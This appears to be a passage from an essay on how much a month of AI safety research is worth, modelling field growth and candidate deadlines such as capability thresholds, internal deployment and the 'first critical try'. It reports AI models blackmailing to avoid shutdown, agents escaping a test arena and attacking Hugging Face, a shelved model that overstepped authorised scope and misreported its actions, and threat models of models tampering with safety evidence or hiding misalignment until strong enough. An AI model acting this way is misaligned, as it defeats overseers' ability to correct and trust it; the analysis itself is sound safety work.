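| Optimistic | Under 5,000 | 100% | 0 |
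| Medium-easy | 5,000 to 100,000 | 75% | 0.54 |
| Whole-field example | 5,000 to 1,000,000 | 43% | 0.31 |
| Medium-hard | 20,000 to 5,000,000 | 16% | 0.29 |
| Pessimistic | No amount is enough | 0% | 0 |

The chance of success is almost five times as high in the medium-easy case as in the medium-hard one, but a month is worth less than twice as much.

Most people would put some probability on several scenarios. Suppose an optimist gives the optimistic scenario 40%, the whole-field range 50% and the pessimistic scenario 10%, while a pessimist gives them 10%, 50% and 40%. The optimist expects a 61% chance of success and the pessimist 31%. Both should value a month at 0.15 percentage points, because only the whole-field range contributes to that value and both give it 50%.

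Some researchers have become more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency lowered his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8% in January 2026. The new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment, so if it is right, all future alignment research together can remove at most 5–8 percentage points of this risk, and the 5 points assumed for a single technique would be far too generous.

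Adrià Garriga-Alonso left a safety job because there seemed to be "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In the comments on *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, Garriga-Alonso argued that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, as bridge builders do. Garriga-Alonso also thought the world would be in terrible shape if every alignment researcher quit. On this view, the field will finish the necessary work well before the deadline, so an extra month is worth little even though the work as a whole is essential.

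The best evidence for optimism comes from current models. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) reported that Anthropic's models became much better aligned over six months of 2025, as measured by AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour. Simple changes to training almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. But researchers could still read and understand what these models did. Leike considers alignment unsolved for models whose actions researchers can't understand, and had seen little progress in 2025 on supervising tasks with no clear right answer.

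Cotton-Barratt warned that one part of a research problem may contain nearly all of its difficulty, so solving the rest may bring the solution only slightly closer. If supervising systems smarter than people is that part, success with today's models is weak evidence about D. Anthropic also warned that a pessimistic scenario might look like an optimistic one until very powerful systems exist.

Hubinger took a similar view in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), using a scale of difficulty from Anthropic's Chris Olah. On this scale, alignment might be as hard as building a steam engine, running the Apollo programme or settling P versus NP, a notoriously difficult question in theoretical computer science. Hubinger thought Apollo-level difficulty was still very possible.

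In early 2024, Hubinger gave odds for three ways training might produce a catastrophically misaligned model: 5–10% for training on text alone, 10–15% for later training that accidentally selects a misaligned character, and 20–25% for training on long tasks in the real world. Hubinger has since cut the first to 1–5%. Even if the three never overlapped, the updated odds would leave at least a 55% chance that none happens. So Hubinger's worry is compatible with a large chance that this part of the problem turns out to be easy.

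Others think the requirement is far out of reach. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. In an August 2026 debate (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was roughly beyond the reach of current human institutions. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the research organisation Resolution, strongly disagreed.

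The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in December 2025 that safe AI was possible but wouldn't happen without regulation, according to Transformer. By October 2026, after OpenAI scrapped a model that had behaved deceptively in tests, *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, in The Information, attributed the view in its title to Russell in the headline. On views like Yudkowsky's, a month of research is worth almost nothing, and delaying the dangerous system by a month could be worth much more.

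AI systems might also do most of the remaining work. Leike argues that people only have to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it, rather than align superintelligence themselves. Human researchers would then have much less to do. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling superintelligence, and that the hope is that AI systems will find a solution as they rapidly improve.

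It isn't clear how to count AI systems' work in researcher-years. A commenter on Leike's essay pointed out that human science corrects its errors because different groups make different mistakes, while many copies of one model may all make the same mistake. If so, a thousand AI researcher-years might produce much less progress toward a reliable solution than a thousand human researcher-years.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, thinks the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If so, much of the probability for D lies within the range of work the field could still do, and a month is valuable. But Greenblatt's estimate that the world could reduce the risk from misalignment to 7% depends on international coordination as well as more safety work, so we can't infer from it how much research alone would achieve.

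Even in a pessimistic scenario, research could be worth more than the zero in the table. Anthropic said that its role would then be to gather evidence that safety techniques can't prevent a catastrophe, and to persuade the world's institutions to stop the development of dangerous systems. That evidence, too, has to arrive before someone builds such a system.

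## How field growth shrinks early gains

As the field grows, a month of safety research represents more work. In the whole-field example, researchers now do 1,500 researcher-years of work a year, or 125 a month. In ten years, they would do about 9,300 a year, or about 780 a month. A project that puts the field a month ahead today will therefore bring forward a technique due in ten years by less than a month.

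Cotton-Barratt worked out how far it does bring it forward, for a funder who adds to a problem that other people are also working on. Suppose the field would reach the work requirement in year n, when it does R(n) researcher-years a year. If someone does extra work w now, the field has w less to do at the end, which saves the time it would have taken at that year's pace:

speed-up ≈ w / R(n)

If the field grows at a rate f, R(n) is R(0) × (1 + f)^n, so a month's work done now becomes 1/(1 + f)^n months by the time the technique is ready. This is how much of the month remains at different rates of growth:

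| Growth per year | Finish in 2 years | Finish in 5 years | Finish in 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| 10% | 25 days | 19 days | 12 days |
| 20% (whole-field example) | 21 days | 12 days | 5 days |
| 40% | 16 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| 100% | 8 days | 1 day | 43 minutes |

If the field grows 20% a year, the lead halves about every four years. One researcher-year of work now brings forward a technique due in two years by about four hours, and one due in ten years by 57 minutes.

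Nobody knows n. For a technique with a deadline, the relevant n is the time until the deadline, because extra work matters only if the technique would otherwise be finished just after the deadline. If the deadline is ten years away, a month's work done now raises the chance of success by 0.05 percentage points. That is worth about 25 microdooms, compared with 150 for a speed-up of a full month.

### Why early work still counts

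The formula gives no reason to delay research until the field is larger. The extra work w counts the same whenever somebody does it, as long as they do it before the technique is finished. A researcher-year, whether done next year or eight years from now, brings a technique due in ten years forward by 57 minutes. An early lead still shrinks when measured in months, because later months contain more work.

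When a solution brings a stream of benefits and there is no deadline, the growth rate can even drop out of the answer. Cotton-Barratt assumed that the field grows steadily and that the requirement is log-uniform. A field that grows twice as fast shrinks early gains about twice as fast, but it is also about twice as likely to find the solution in each coming year. The expected benefit of one more unit of resources is then roughly

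p × B / (R(0) × ln(y/z)),

where B is the yearly benefit of a solution, z is the total spent so far, and p is the chance of success by the time the total reaches y. In Cotton-Barratt's fusion example, with B at $1 trillion, current spending at $5 billion a year and a 50% chance of success by the time the total has grown a hundredfold, an extra dollar brings about $22 of benefit.

With a fixed deadline, growth lowers the value of work done now, because the field will do more work before the deadline anyway. If the field in the example grew by 40% a year instead of 20%, its chance of success within ten years would rise from 43% to 61%, and a month's work now would add 0.02 percentage points to that chance instead of 0.05.

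Diminishing returns strengthen the case for early work. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that earlier work is preferable, all else being equal, partly because extra work has diminishing returns and more people will work on these risks later. If doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more research, as in Cook and Corlouer's model, a field whose staff grows by 20% a year increases its output by 5.6% a year. A month of the field's work now would then equal 18 days of its work in ten years. An extra researcher-year now would also produce about 3.6 times as much research as an extra one in ten years.

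### How fast the safety field is growing

The most detailed count of AI safety staff adds up estimates for organisations known to work on the subject, based on their team pages, LinkedIn and published research. In September 2025 it came to about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in the 2022 version. An exponential curve fitted to the technical figures since 2010 grows by 21% a year, close to the example's 20%.

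That rate is probably too low for recent years. The curve assumes every organisation has always had its current staff, so Google DeepMind appears with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. Doubling between 2022 and 2025 is growth of 26% a year, though some of that may come from adding organisations that the first version missed.

The totals are also rough. The count lists 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at 18. It also misses many academics and Chinese groups. One reader noticed that revisions kept raising earlier figures, and inferred that the latest total might be 50–100% too low. With that correction and another year's growth, there would now be between 1,100 and 1,450 technical researchers, compared with 1,500 in the example.

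Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is "pretty confident" that thousands of people work on misalignment, rather than tens of thousands. Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred people, based on a rough estimate of how AI companies are staffed. The two figures probably differ mostly because Todd and Olson count different groups of people.

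AI safety publications have grown much faster than staff. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), even though one of the conferences had yet to take place that year.

That is almost a doubling every year, but 100% would be the wrong growth rate to use in the formula. The conference figures leave out preprints, reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears, so some of the growth may be work moving into conferences. The classification also includes papers only loosely connected to catastrophic risk. And the pace can't last, because seven more years of it would mean about 110,000 safety papers a year, nine times as many as the conferences accepted on all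 subjects in 2026.

Growth looks slower in some countries under a broader definition. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* page counts 11,829 articles with American authors between 2019 and 2024, five times as many as the conference total for the whole world. American output grew by 66% over the period, or about 11% a year, while Chinese output grew by 365%, or about 36% a year.

R(n) for a particular technique should include only work that helps finish it. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the conferences, 657 were on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, but only nine were on control, which aims to keep models from doing harm even if they are misaligned. A small topic like control could grow far faster than the field, in which case early gains there would also shrink faster.

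Headcount may also rise faster than useful output. Fellowship programmes expect to train 2,000–2,500 technical researchers in 2026, more than the estimated size of the technical field. Not all of them will find jobs in the field, because organisations have too few senior people to supervise newcomers and prefer to hire researchers who can already work independently.

### Work that keeps its lead

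The calculation assumes that other people will put in the same effort whatever the extra worker does. Cotton-Barratt called this assumption "unresponsive funding" and noted that good work might instead attract others by showing that the problem is worth their time, or drive them away by using up the best opportunities. Cotton-Barratt expected little response in the very short term, possibly some attraction in the medium term, and displacement in the long term as other funders adjust.

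An early lead lasts longer when more of the field's growth comes from earlier work attracting new people. If all the growth comes this way, a month's work now would attract about 23 more researchers, whose work would attract others. Over ten years, the original 125 researcher-years would bring in about 650 more, and the field would stay a full month ahead. If only half the growth comes from earlier work, the month shrinks to 12 days, and if none does, it shrinks to 5.

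The conference data suggest that much of the growth has other causes. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of the 954 that could be checked in 2026. The number of papers also more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, soon after the release of ChatGPT made AI a much more popular subject. Some of the newcomers surely built on earlier safety research, but nobody has traced the citations to see how many.

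The gain is smaller if extra work leads others to withdraw. For example, if other funders withdrew one researcher-year for every two added, the five days would become two and a half.

Some work also makes later researchers more productive. TransformerLens, for example, is a software library that saves people from writing their own tools to examine language models. In the whole-field example, researchers do about 42,700 researcher-years of work over the next ten years. A tool that makes them all 1% more productive adds the equivalent of 427 researcher-years, which brings the finish forward by 17 days. If building the tool takes 125 researcher-years, the gain is more than three times what the same effort would add if spent on the research itself.

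The tool saves less time than direct research if the finish is only two years away. The field will do only 3,600 researcher-years of work by then, so a 1% improvement saves 6 days, while direct research would save 21. Even over ten years, the tool's advantage depends on nobody else building it. If someone would have made an equally good one two years later, only the first two years of extra productivity count, and the gain falls from 17 days to a little over one.

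Field growth also doesn't shrink a lead in work that more people can't speed up. If a technique needs an 18-month trial, starting the trial a month sooner saves a full month, provided it is on the project's critical path.

### Ord on when labour is worth most

The formulas give every researcher-year before the finish the same weight. Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) that the value of an hour of work depends heavily on when someone does it and what they use it for.

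The main reason to delay is what Ord called nearsightedness. People see distant dangers less clearly, so they are more likely to work on the wrong thing. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may learn that a different risk was more important, that policy work would have done more good, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

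Three other uses of labour are worth more when they come early. Course setting means working out which direction to take, and a field that changes direction sooner wastes less effort. Self-improvement means building lasting abilities, for example by training a researcher or making an organisation more efficient. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord guessed that growth and course setting could be worth ten times as much as ordinary work, and that an early hour of movement building could produce a hundred hours of later work.

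If that last guess is right, a researcher who spends a year on recruitment brings a technique due in ten years forward by about four days, compared with 57 minutes for a year of direct research. This gain requires the recruits to do research, rather than recruit in turn, before the technique is finished. In *How valuable is movement growth*, Cotton-Barratt called it obvious that movement building can't always be better than direct work, and later added that some problems may need only a small community. Ord also warned that a movement that grows too fast might lose its values or collapse.

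Ord was less sure about serial depth, the number of research stages that must happen in sequence. Serial depth is a reason to start some research early, but the business examples Ord knew of involved a couple of years at most.

These are guesses, and Ord suggested that quantitative models might improve on them. Changes in safety research offer some evidence of nearsightedness. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found that the largest topic from 2020 to 2022 was adversarial robustness, which deals with inputs designed to make a model fail. Interpretability overtook it in 2023, and work on deceptive models and tests for dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing. A researcher choosing a topic in 2020 would have had trouble predicting this. But work on a topic that loses its lead isn't necessarily wasted, and RLHF is an early technique that turned out to be useful.

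Some of Ord's reasons for the tenfold discount also overlap with corrections made elsewhere in a calculation. The definition of a speed-up already accounts for others doing the work anyway, and R(n) can account for later tools making it easier. Multiplying by a tenth as well would count these effects twice.

Ord cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, so Ord recommended concentrating on course setting, self-improvement and growth for the next decade, then moving towards research on specific risks. That decade has passed, and Christiano thinks superintelligence could be only a year away. The same argument now favours direct research much more strongly, because recruits have less time to become useful and researchers can study systems much closer to the dangerous ones.

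Even in 2014, Ord made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was credible, give the subject academic standing or help with fundraising. In each case the research was valuable because it would improve the direction of the field or help it grow.

### If AI systems do the later research

AI systems could raise R(n) much faster than recruitment. *We should try to automate AI safety work ASAP* describes a scenario in which many thousands of copies of an AI system work in parallel, each about as productive as a top human researcher. Suppose the deadline in the whole-field example is five years away, and 10,000 copies, each counting as one researcher, start work three years from now. In the fifth year the field would do 13,700 researcher-years of work instead of 3,700, so a month's work done today would bring the finish forward by 3 days instead of 12.

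Field growth shrinks the risk reduction from early work proportionally less than it shrinks the speed-up. The AI systems add 20,000 researcher-years before the deadline, which raises the chance of success from 23% to 38%. A month's work today then speeds up the field by about a quarter as many days, but it still adds 0.06 percentage points to that chance, compared with 0.14 without the AI systems. Each day gained adds more to the chance of success because the faster field is more likely to be close to a solution when the deadline comes.

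Safety research may not gain that much. Ryan Greenblatt has suggested, "quite optimistically", that AI might speed it up threefold for one year and tenfold for another, with half the benefit lost to delays and other difficulties. That would equal six extra years of work, or about 15,500 researcher-years at the size the field would have reached in three years.

These sums treat human and AI work as interchangeable. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* calls this the additive model. In its multiplicative model, people mostly direct and judge research done by AI systems. Output then depends on how well those people understand the problem, so what they learn today could be worth ten times as much later. As in the tool-building case, if a month's work today made people even 1% better at directing the AI systems, it would add 200 researcher-years to the 20,000, more than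 the 125 it took.

One reply to the essay was that human supervisors won't be the limiting factor for long. Developers might instead be unable to use their best models because they can't tell whether they are safe. On that view, today's researchers should work on methods for overseeing AI systems, which would help with every other problem, and on conceptual and policy questions that will be hard to speed up with AI. Both sides agree that much of today's most valuable work prepares for later research, but they disagree about whether expertise or oversight will be scarcer.

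R(n) could also fall at the crucial time. Some safety researchers expect that most of the important work will happen after a company trains the first model capable of catastrophe but before deploying it. Only the company's own safety staff might have access to the model, and there could be far fewer of them than there are safety researchers today. If there were 50, they would need two and a half years to do the 125 researcher-years of work that today's field does in a month. Experiments on today's weaker models can't replace most of that work, but if they replaced even 1% of it, a month's research now would save nine days. Sceptics answer that experiments on unrepresentative models can also mislead people and so delay the work.

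AI may also fail to do the later research at all. *Can we safely automate alignment research* argues that there is a real chance of automating this work safely, but that failure is plausible. Human researchers are slow and scarce, and they may have little time to finish a huge amount of work. If AI fails, the human-only figures for R(n) apply, but AI might still speed up capabilities research and bring the deadline closer.

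Suppose the deadline in the whole-field example moves from ten years away to three. The chance of success falls from 43% to 15%. A month of work done now brings forward a technique due at the deadline by 18 days instead of 5, and raises the chance of success by 0.21 percentage points instead of 0.05. Today's research is worth about four times as much because the field has so little time to do more research before the deadline.

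## Which moments could be the deadline

The *decisive moment* is the event that sets a technique's deadline. People have proposed several such events, from a test result at an AI company to the first launch of a system that could kill everyone. These events may be years apart, so a technique can be early for one and far too late for another.

### Capability thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger protections. Some models have already crossed one, so these crossings are the earliest candidates for the deadline.

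OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets deadlines for safeguards at two thresholds. For a model that reaches the High threshold, the deadline is launch, because OpenAI doesn't deploy the model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs safeguards while it is still in training, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the rating means the model can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's protections included stricter isolation, encrypted copies of the model, monitoring of everything it does, and an alignment test it had to pass before staff could use it.

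It was hard to tell when OpenAI's models reached the Critical level. In July, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was treating its newest model as High at the time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that if this didn't count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought Critical might require a worse flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. When OpenAI did change its assessment, for a different model, it said only that it could not rule out Critical abilities.

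Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, for misuse, AI research and misalignment. Google DeepMind (2024) planned to run "early warning evaluations" often enough to get notice before a model reached a level. Such a warning would give researchers a rough estimate of how much time they had left, which the deadline model needs. But the company still judges for itself whether a model has reached a level, with little outside accountability, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the April 2026 version.

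Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for models that help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, models that help expert teams invent new ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Each requires different techniques. For example, classifiers that block dangerous answers are the main protection against amateur weapon-makers, but they do little to stop a model from sabotaging its developer's research.

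### Whether companies wait

Suppose a model crosses a threshold before the required safeguard is ready. If the company waits, finishing the safeguard a month sooner mostly means launching the model a month sooner. If the company goes ahead anyway, that month could determine whether the model runs with the safeguard. Safety research therefore reduces risk most when companies don't keep to their thresholds.

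In the earlier example of a technique expected 12 months late, a month of acceleration was worth about 520 microdooms, assuming nobody waits. If there is a 50% chance that the developer would wait for the technique, the figure falls to 260, and at 90% it falls to about 50. These figures don't account for rivals, who might launch a similar system while the developer waits.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

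Anthropic argued that if one careful developer pauses and the others don't, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It still promises to delay in two circumstances. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In other cases it would "strongly consider" pausing.

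Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read Anthropic's October filing for its stock market listing as confirming that it won't slow down unless the industry does. In 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI*, 2025).

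OpenAI has nevertheless held models back. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and didn't restart one large run until 28 August, when new safety and security requirements were in place. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

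A month later OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope users had authorised and whether it reported what it had done during a task.

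This is good evidence that a failed test can stop a launch, even one only weeks away. It is weaker evidence about what a company would do if stopping meant a much longer delay. OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the decision set it back weeks rather than years. The model also failed because of its behaviour, not because of a published capability threshold, so outsiders couldn't have predicted the decision from the thresholds.

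In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) argued that a private company shouldn't be the one to make such a decision. A deadline is hard to estimate because a company can change its own standard, and is most likely to do so when a rival is ahead.

### Use inside the company

Developers usually use a new model for their own coding and experiments before they sell it. A misaligned model could do lasting damage at that stage. Anthropic is most concerned that models used within AI companies could manipulate how their successors are trained or tamper with the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

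Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion. It already reviewed safety cases, which are detailed arguments that a model's risks are manageable, before external launches. Google DeepMind (2025) extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced AI research abilities.

By this moment a developer needs ways to watch its AI agents, limit what they can reach and check the code they write. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that some of these protections are needed even earlier. Seetharaman reported that the agents in that attack escaped from a testing arena, so a good enough barrier was needed before testing began.

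The company chooses the date of internal deployment, so it knows that date exactly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes a review before a model goes into internal use. Outsiders may learn of the deployment much later. Anthropic's policy allows it 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. An independent researcher building a monitor might therefore miss the deadline without knowing it.

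METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which the nonprofit, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

### Full automation of AI research

Once AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers, they might improve themselves faster than people can study them. A safety technique that still needs a year of human work could then arrive several generations of models too late.

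There are two ways to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The first, which is close to full automation, is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second, an earlier warning sign, is that the rate of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily double the rate of progress, which also depends on other things.

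Anthropic's plans for this threshold include better security against the best-resourced attackers, logs of all critical AI development, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. The company also recommends that all AI developers be able to argue that even their own chief executives couldn't misuse the models to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic has struggled to tell whether it has crossed the threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not, but ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. METR reviewed the company's case for very low risk from automated research that month and found it inadequately supported (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). In July, Anthropic revised the definition again and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize". By August, its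 best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models scored too high to be told apart, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's data. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. But the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*), so outsiders can't check the conclusion.

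On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Expectations matter here because, as *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains, the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time benchmarks show it. A week earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only after it occurred.

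The doubling falls short of full automation. Anthropic's newest released model doesn't seem close to replacing the company's whole research staff. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's results puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, less than a year away (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

OpenAI has a threshold for self-improvement too. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that no outside group evaluated GPT-5.5 for self-improvement, although outsiders did test its biological and cybersecurity abilities. It also says OpenAI never defines the protections that would meet its Critical standard. If so, researchers can't tell which protections they have to finish.

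Safety researchers often call the period around full automation "crunch time". The term has no agreed definition, but it usually means the last stretch before AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful, when AI already does much of the research and a few decisions matter a great deal. The deadline can be the start or the end of this period, depending on the work. A method for checking research done by AIs has to be ready when crunch time starts, while a technique that those AIs could help finish may only have to be ready before it ends.

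### Handing safety work to AI

If people follow Leike's plan and leave the rest of alignment research to a trusted AI, the deadline for human researchers is the handover. By then they need good evidence that the AI researchers aren't deceiving them or making errors that nobody will catch.

People are more likely to hand over the work gradually, checking a little less each month, than all at once, which would make the moment of handover harder to recognise. Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its models already includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. This is far from a handover, because people still make the final decision. But Anthropic anticipates in its policy that AI systems might later do much of the research behind such assessments, and that they could manipulate the evidence.

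A gradual handover also makes a delay harder to correct. If the test of whether AI researchers can be trusted is ready only after those AIs have helped to design it, people may not be able to rely on the result.

### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's candidate is the first time anyone runs an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned, which he called the "first critical try" in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). Engineers normally learn from failures, but nobody would survive a failure here to learn from it. Any alignment technique the system needs must therefore be ready beforehand and work the first time, on a kind of system nobody has safely tested.

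Nothing unusual may be visible when this moment comes, because a misaligned model that could tell it was too weak to succeed would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough. Whether it could succeed also depends on its opportunities, such as how many copies are running and what they can access, so the same model might be harmless on an isolated computer but catastrophic in a data centre.

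Company tests might give some warning, but Anthropic's August report lists two limitations that could make the last test before the critical try falsely reassuring. Models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and their relevant abilities and inclinations might change suddenly as they get larger.

### The point of no return

The last chance to prevent a catastrophe may come well before the catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued this in *The date of AI takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020). His "point of no return" is the day when people trying to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. That day could come years before a takeover.

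In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, a developer keeps a powerful AI safely contained, but nobody knows how to align it and competitors will soon deploy their own. In another, AI products make so much money that political opposition prevents any slowdown. In a third, which could happen before the dangerous AI exists, AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously.

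People might recognise such a point only years later, if at all. This point matters most for work that depends on other people's cooperation. Evidence that convinces governments has to reach them while they can still act, whereas a better training method might remain useful as long as one careful developer is in the lead.

Treating the catastrophe as the deadline, instead of the point of no return, overstates the field's chance of success. In the whole-field example, that chance is 43% if the deadline is ten years away. If the catastrophe is ten years away but the point of no return comes two years earlier, the chance is 35%, and a month's work today raises it by 0.07 percentage points instead of 0.05.

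### Different techniques, different deadlines

These moments matter to different techniques, and a late technique isn't always useless:

| Technique | Has to be ready before | If it is late |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated test environments | Testing of a model that could break out | Contains later models |
| Security against theft of a model | The model's training produces something worth stealing | Can't recover a stolen copy |
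| Monitoring of AI agents | Internal deployment | May miss sabotage that has already happened |
| Classifiers that block weapons advice | Public release | Stops later users |
| Tests for trustworthy AI researchers | Handover of safety work | The AI may have influenced the tests |
| Alignment of superintelligence | The first critical try | No use |

Even a technique with a known finish date can have several margins, depending on which deadline is used. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its own weapons classifiers at least as well as the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a target date of 1 January 2027 and records that the company finished on 6 October 2026, about 12 weeks early.

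Anthropic's policy lists the same kind of testing among its plans for the automated research threshold. If the deadline was Anthropic's announcement that it had met that threshold, the work was five weeks early. But METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from 15 July had already crossed the threshold. If they had, the work was 12 weeks late. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic lean towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it.

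No catastrophe followed in either case, and METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. METR calls this an "early warning" threshold. Companies can set thresholds well below the level of real danger, so a technique that isn't ready when a threshold is crossed may still be ready by the decisive moment. A model that treats every threshold as the deadline will overestimate how often safety work comes too late.

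The choice of moment matters most when people know the dates well. Suppose a team expects to finish a monitor on the day a developer releases a new model, six months after the developer starts using it internally. If the standard deviation is 3 months for the monitor's finish date and 2 months for each of the other dates, a one-month speed-up adds 10.9 percentage points to the chance of being ready for the release but only 3.5 to the chance of being ready for internal use.

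Suppose a monitor would remove 5 percentage points of catastrophe risk. If all of that risk comes from the public release, the month of acceleration is worth about 5,500 microdooms. If it all comes from internal use, the month is worth about 1,700, and if the risk is split equally, about 3,600. A funder who picks the wrong moment as the deadline could therefore misjudge the value of the same research by a factor of three.

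### A long series of deployments

Some people reject the search for a single decisive moment. OpenAI's 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company once saw the arrival of AGI as a sudden event, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, developers make each system safe by learning from the one before. Garriga-Alonso makes a similar point with the comparison to bridge builders mentioned earlier.

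Two events in 2026 give this view some support, because people noticed each problem while they could still respond. OpenAI strengthened its test environments after its agents escaped, and it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed alignment tests.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, replied to this kind of argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that however many weaker systems come before it, some AI will be the first that could kill everyone, and all the lessons until then will come from systems that couldn't. An escape that ends with an apology to Hugging Face doesn't show that the same defences would hold against an AI with a real chance of taking over.

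Christiano took a position between these in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that there is a first critical try but argued that people can learn from failures before it. I think it is right to separate these two claims.

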